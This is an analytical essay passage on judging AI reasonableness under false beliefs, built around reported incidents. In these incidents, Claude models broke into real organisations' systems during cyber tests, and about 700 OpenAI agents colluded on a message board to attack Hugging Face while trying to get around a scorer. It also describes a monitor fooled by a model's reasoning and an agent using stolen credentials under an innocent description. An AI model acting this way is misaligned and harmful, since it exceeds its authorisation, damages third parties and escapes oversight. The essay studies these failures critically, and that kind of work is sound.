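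If the rater also sees a working program with a hole, notices the hole and rates the program −7, the hole must be worth −7 − 3 = −10. The first program's true value is therefore also −7, despite its rating of 3. This works even if the rater catches only some holes, as long as the developers know which ones. More generally, the developers can be sure of recovering the true values if every combination of features that can really occur can be built by adding and subtracting combinations that raters believe they see.

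The hard part is finding out what the raters believed. Lang and Forré show that a richer account of those beliefs can replace an exact one if it can represent everything in the true account and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest using the internal representations of a very capable AI model for the true features, and an adapted version of the same model for what a rater would notice. Developers could adapt the model by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, or by going back to an earlier, less capable stage of its training.

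They offer this as a preliminary idea and report no experiments. An early version of a model may well miss different things from a person, and a capable model asked to think like a less informed one may itself be subject to the curse of knowledge. If it wrongly assumes that the rater noticed the hole in the first program, it will interpret the 3 points as approval of the program, including the hole. Training based only on that rating could then reward the assistant for writing similar programs.

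## Judging whether an AI system acted reasonably

Incident investigators, like raters during a model's training, judge a system from a record of what it did and must infer what it believed. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests, and said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that these systems were simulations. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this claim and accepted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

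### What the models had been told and what they found

The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access but set no limits on where they could look. But a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the breached organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach, and later found a fourth incident, from January.

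| Model | Signs that the systems were real | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A live website with hundreds of users | The company was real, but probably part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Mythos 5 | Genuine security certificates, and outside machines installing its software | The whole internet was simulated | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Genuine certificates, and later a real company's name | First a sealed copy of the internet, then a real company | Stopped after recognising the company |
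| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines with no clear link to the exercise | They belonged to the exercise | Continued until its budget ran out |

After failing to find the flag where it was supposed to look, Opus 4.7 attacked the website of a real company with the same name as the fictional one, knowing that the company was real. To find out why, Anthropic paused the record of one run at many points and questioned the model. The model said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had no permission.

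Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays, and in about 67% when a registration record showed that the business was years old. The rate fell to 23% with a notice forbidding access, and to zero with a firm instruction from the operator. Opus 4.7's important mistake was therefore about whether it had permission, which it hardly ever considered unprompted.

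Mythos 5 decided to publish a harmful software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early on, it wrote that the registry seemed to be on the real internet and that publishing there would be a real attack and "not okay". One step later, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, it took the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged, which resembles Gemini 3's mistake about the year. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

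The internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the target down after 24 hours. The model looked for it elsewhere, tested at length whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it wasn't. It then broke into unrelated systems before recognising a real company and stopping. In July, Anthropic cited the model's stopping as a hopeful sign. But when Anthropic later replayed the run from the point of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

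### Whether the evidence supported a simulation

The prompt gave the models good reason to expect a simulation, and test designers often include realistic details, so one genuine-looking certificate should not have changed a model's conclusion. Many such signs together could have. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign was only twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, the chance that the internet was real would be about 2%. After seven independent signs, it would be about 56%.

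Signs that an environment is real are not fully independent, because a designer who fakes certificates will probably fake other things too. Even so, a model that dismisses each sign as a realistic detail and then forgets it can never take their combined evidence into account. Mythos 5 even treated the machines that installed its package as scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the run, one at a time, to test whether the model could recognise the signs of a real system. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly said so for only about 1%. Anthropic attributes the difference to biased reasoning.

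Some of the difference may be justified, however, because the copies saw the results without the preceding context. The original had read that it had no internet access, which should have made it more sceptical of each result. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, but it does not show how much of the original's scepticism was unjustified.

Replays in which Anthropic changed the evidence give a better reason to doubt the model. When Anthropic made the signs of a real internet clearer just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, much as before. If it had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less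 common. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet reliably stopped the model from publishing by its original route.

Anthropic's tools for reading Mythos 5's internal activity gave weak signs of doubts that the model hadn't expressed, but the company calls these results inconclusive. The model also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note, in 27% of cases instead of 13%. That makes its stated confidence less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the model was lying.

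### How the verdict changes with the standard

To judge whether an act was *reasonable*, and not just rational by one of the four standards, someone also has to decide how much other people's losses should count. Let G be the value of finishing the exercise, H the harm of attacking an outsider's real system without permission, and p the probability that the target is such a system. If p is the same whichever way the attack turns out, continuing makes sense only when

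(1 − p) × G > p × H

or when H is less than (1 − p) / p times G.

| Answer given to Anthropic's questions | p | Continuing makes sense only if the harm is less than |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, at first | 5% | 19 × G |
| Mythos 5, after a challenge | 1 to 2% | 49 to 99 × G |
| Opus 4.7, on average | 25% | 3 × G |

Breaking into a real company is surely more than 19 times as bad as leaving a practice exercise unfinished. So if the answers of 5% and 25% reflected what the models believed, and if outsiders' losses count properly, neither model can pass even the belief-relative standard by saying that its target was *probably* part of the exercise. (Mythos 5 did point out that its next step was only to register an account, which was not the harmful part of the plan.)

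These answers may not have been sincere, or may not describe what the model believed during the original run. Mythos 5 lowered its figure after Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a 5% risk, which looks more like defending a decision than reporting a belief. If it was really almost certain that the internet was simulated, publishing the package could have been reasonable by its own beliefs:

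| Standard | Was publishing the package reasonable? |
|---|---|
| Belief-relative | Only if the model was almost certain that the registry was simulated |
| Evidence-relative | Probably not, given how many signs it had met |
| Observer-relative (operators before the review) | Quite possibly, because they thought the environment was sealed |
| Fact-relative | No, because the registry and the victims were real |

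The operators' beliefs give the oddest verdict, because by those beliefs the harmful act was a clever solution to the exercise. Anthropic thinks publishing the package could plausibly have been an intended solution. A staff member who watched the model do it, and shared the mistaken belief that the internet was closed off, might well have approved.

An observer who reads the actor's reasoning can also adopt its mistake. Anthropic tested a monitoring program that reads models' reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. It would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. This is almost the reverse of the curse of knowledge, since the monitor relied too heavily on the actor's beliefs instead of its own evidence.

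Anthropic later rebuilt the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of these tests, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time. Their actions hurt nobody and may have been reasonable by all four standards. A developer still has reason to worry, because the same claim preceded the attack on real systems. However, the tests can't show how the newer models would act if they mistook a real system for a simulation.

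### Failing to check, and giving false information

Even if the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, we can still ask whether it should have tested that belief. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests after reaching the real internet, though it searched for money and phone numbers, which an exercise was unlikely to require. Failing to test the belief is a separate fault from what the model did next, as with the mine foreman who doesn't use his telephone.

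The order of events makes this worse. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 just after it had committed to publishing, the model acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published, it almost never did, even though most of the evidence it had gathered in between pointed to a real internet. A model that talks itself out of a doubt in this way is closer to Clifford's shipowner than to someone who never had reason to doubt.

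The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether its environment was real, so any fault lies in how it interpreted the results. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of those results to be signs of a real internet, while the original had judged only 31% that way. Each time Anthropic asked the model whether it had been biased, it at least partly conceded that it had. It also seemed willing to stop if it could. When Anthropic replayed the run with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

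The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and used a command to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the session going. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. This makes Anthropic considerably more responsible for the pressure the model was under. But the model could still have done nothing, and being unable to leave did not give it a reason to break into other people's machines.

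The operators also made mistakes about the facts, and they could have checked them more easily than the models could. In July, Anthropic listed several precautions that might have prevented the incidents, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs as the tests ran and telling the models which systems were in scope. So the operators believed the false information they gave the models, but their evidence did not justify much confidence in it.

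SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck, who argues that authorisation must be built into the infrastructure rather than depend on a model's view of its situation. This is good advice for preventing the next breach, because a closed connection works even when the model is wrong about its situation, but it doesn't excuse the model. Anthropic could have prevented the attack by closing the connection, and Opus 4.7 could have prevented it by asking whether it had permission.

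### Attacks without the same excuse

In the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, the agents knew their target was real. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw in a program. Many tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

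The agents were clearly instructed to use only the specified flaw. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope, and one justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and "peers [were] doing it". At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

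The agents did have one important false belief. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the secret text that proved success. So although they had worked out how to produce the text within hours of setting up the board, they didn't submit it. Much of their later activity, including the attack, was an attempt to learn about this check or get around it. But OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

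By the fact-relative standard, the attack was pointless even as cheating. By the agents' own beliefs, looking for information about the scorer made some sense, although METR notes that they often had no clear idea how Hugging Face would provide it. If acting reasonably also requires staying within the limits of their instructions, the attack was unreasonable given their beliefs, their evidence or the facts. Their mistake about the scorer helps explain the attack but can't excuse it, because they would have had no right to break into Hugging Face even if the check had been real.

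METR warns that its report may be too charitable because it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these often sided with the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change under an innocent description, and the AI reading the transcript failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

OpenAI is also partly to blame. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and trying to solve those tasks led agents to look for other routes. One researcher told METR that the agents had also learned to cooperate with other agents in some settings, and they may have mistaken requests on the message board for instructions.

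The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet while the Institute was testing it. This time the operators had given it internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection can't explain what happened. The incident makes it harder to attribute Mythos 5's earlier conduct entirely to Anthropic's false statement about the internet. But whether it acted reasonably in this incident would still depend on what the Institute had told it about its limits.

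### Honest and reasonable mistakes in law

Courts have long had to decide what to do with people who act on false beliefs, and the answer depends partly on what the judgment is for. In *R v Williams (Gladstone)*, an English case from the 1980s, a man saw someone struggling with a youth and hit him to protect the youth. The other man had in fact been trying to detain the youth after a robbery. The Court of Appeal held that Williams should be judged on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, even if his belief was unreasonable. (An unreasonable belief may still be evidence that the person didn't really hold it.)

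The test is stricter in a civil claim for damages. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), a police officer had shot an unarmed man during a raid, apparently believing that he was in danger. A criminal court had acquitted the officer, but the House of Lords held that in a civil claim such a mistake would be a defence only if it was reasonable as well as honest. So for this defence, criminal courts deciding whether to punish use something like the belief-relative standard, while civil courts deciding who should bear a loss use something closer to the evidence-relative one.

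The same distinction would matter to a human who did what Opus 4.7 did. Under England's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence of unauthorised access only if they know that the access is unauthorised. Someone who sincerely thought the company had agreed to take part would have a defence, even if they had been careless in believing it. The company could still argue in a civil claim that any sensible tester would have checked.

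The classic case on carelessness is *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. Over several weeks, people warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. It caught fire, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, and shouldn't suffer for lacking a higher intelligence. The court refused to let the standard of care vary with each person's judgement and asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done.

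Under this rule, if a prudent tester would have stopped when the exercise seemed to require a search for cryptocurrency, it doesn't matter that Mythos 5 sincerely found the simulation plausible. But Menlove's neighbours had given him correct warnings about the hay, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos 5 false assurances about the internet. A fair comparison has to assume that the prudent tester received the same assurances.

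In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". It also held that the officer's motives, good or bad, don't matter. The case arose after Dethorne Graham, who was diabetic, hurried in and out of a shop because he needed sugar and the queue was too long. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in, and Graham was injured while officers held him.

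An investigator who knows that the internet was real may judge with this kind of hindsight, and knowing that 15 systems installed the package may add outcome bias. One safeguard is to give the record to someone who doesn't know how it ended. Anthropic came close to this when it gave other models the record up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to proceed every time, and most of the others declined in more than half of cases, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. Unlike the copies that saw isolated results, these models had the same context as Mythos 5.

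The result suggests that Mythos 5 fell below the standard of its peers. However, peers should not be the only standard, because a mistake can be unreasonable even if every available model makes it. At a decision point in the internal research model's run, for example, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, as the original model had.

Lawyers also distinguish recklessness from negligence in a way that Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic calls a model reckless if it tends to keep pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, a reckless person consciously disregards a serious risk, while a negligent person should be aware of the risk but isn't. If Mythos 5's early answers reflected what it believed, it was reckless by the Code's definition when it committed to publishing. If its later denials did too, it was only negligent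 by the time it published.

### Standards for agents without intentions

A legal test that depends on what an AI system intended may be impossible to apply, and could let the system's owners escape liability. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, and propose that courts hold the programs to objective standards. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, given the information it has. Or the court could ignore intentions and either require reasonable care or impose *strict liability*, which makes someone pay for harm even if they were careful.

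Ayres and Balkin argue that the people and companies that design, deploy and use a program must meet the standard of reasonable care, rather than the program itself. On this view, a court could find that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of that standard and hold a company responsible without deciding whether the model really believed it was in a simulation.

A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result on a small scale in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, a finding that didn't depend on what the chatbot knew or intended.

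One objection is that the first of Ayres and Balkin's options still depends on what the program knew. What Opus 4.7 could foresee depends on whether "what it knows" includes the lack of any agreement with the company, so the dispute about its beliefs comes up again. A court could avoid this by asking what a careful agent would have inferred from the same prompt and results, but it would then have to define a careful agent.

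The obvious standard is a human professional, and Anthropic used it in its July report when it said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to would probably have alerted a human participant. But AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people. A system that can read a thousand pages in a minute should perhaps notice a warning on page 300 that we would excuse a person for missing, though it may lack a person's sense of how a real office or website normally works. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that once automated systems are safer than people at a task, they should eventually set the standard for people too. That seems sensible for driving, where accident rates are fairly easy to compare, but much harder to apply to an open-ended cyberattack exercise that nobody has run before.

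Another objection is that a single verdict on "the AI" can hide who should have been more careful. The early Opus 4.6 incident involved a firm that built the environment, a developer whose abort command failed and a model that kept acting. A court that finds the model's conduct unreasonable still has to divide the loss between the two companies. Strict liability avoids some arguments about fault, but a company that has to pay regardless of its conduct may learn little about whether to rewrite its prompts, retrain its model or fix its network.

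Negligence also depends on what people could foresee, and this changes as incidents become known. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told clients that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A company that leaves a test environment connected to the internet today will find it much harder to argue that nobody could have expected trouble.

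### Whether people blame the system

Experiments suggest that many people are willing to blame a machine, though most philosophers think this makes no sense. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 347 participants a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. Participants were more willing to say that a more sophisticated system knew about the risk, and those who said it knew tended to blame it more. The results also suggested that they shifted blame away from the human who used the system.

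Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared a human, a company and a robot that each knowingly took the same serious risk. The 513 participants attributed fairly similar levels of knowledge and blame to all three. The researchers suspected that people might be saying the robot "knew" only metaphorically, so they offered that option, but participants mostly didn't choose it.

Unexpectedly, participants blamed the robot less when someone was harmed than when nobody was, whereas people usually blame a human more when a risk turns out badly. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there is real harm, people worry about letting the responsible humans escape blame. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and the effect comes from one story and needs to be repeated with others.

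Later work was less reassuring. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Kneer and Markus Christen asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved.

In these experiments about risk, participants learn from the story what the system knew. Readers of an incident report have to rely on the developer's account of that, and the developer has an interest in where the blame goes. In its July account, Anthropic stressed that the models had been misinformed, which directed attention to the people who ran the tests. Its later account is harsher about the models and probably more accurate, but if readers respond as Kneer and Christen's participants did, they may also blame the company less.
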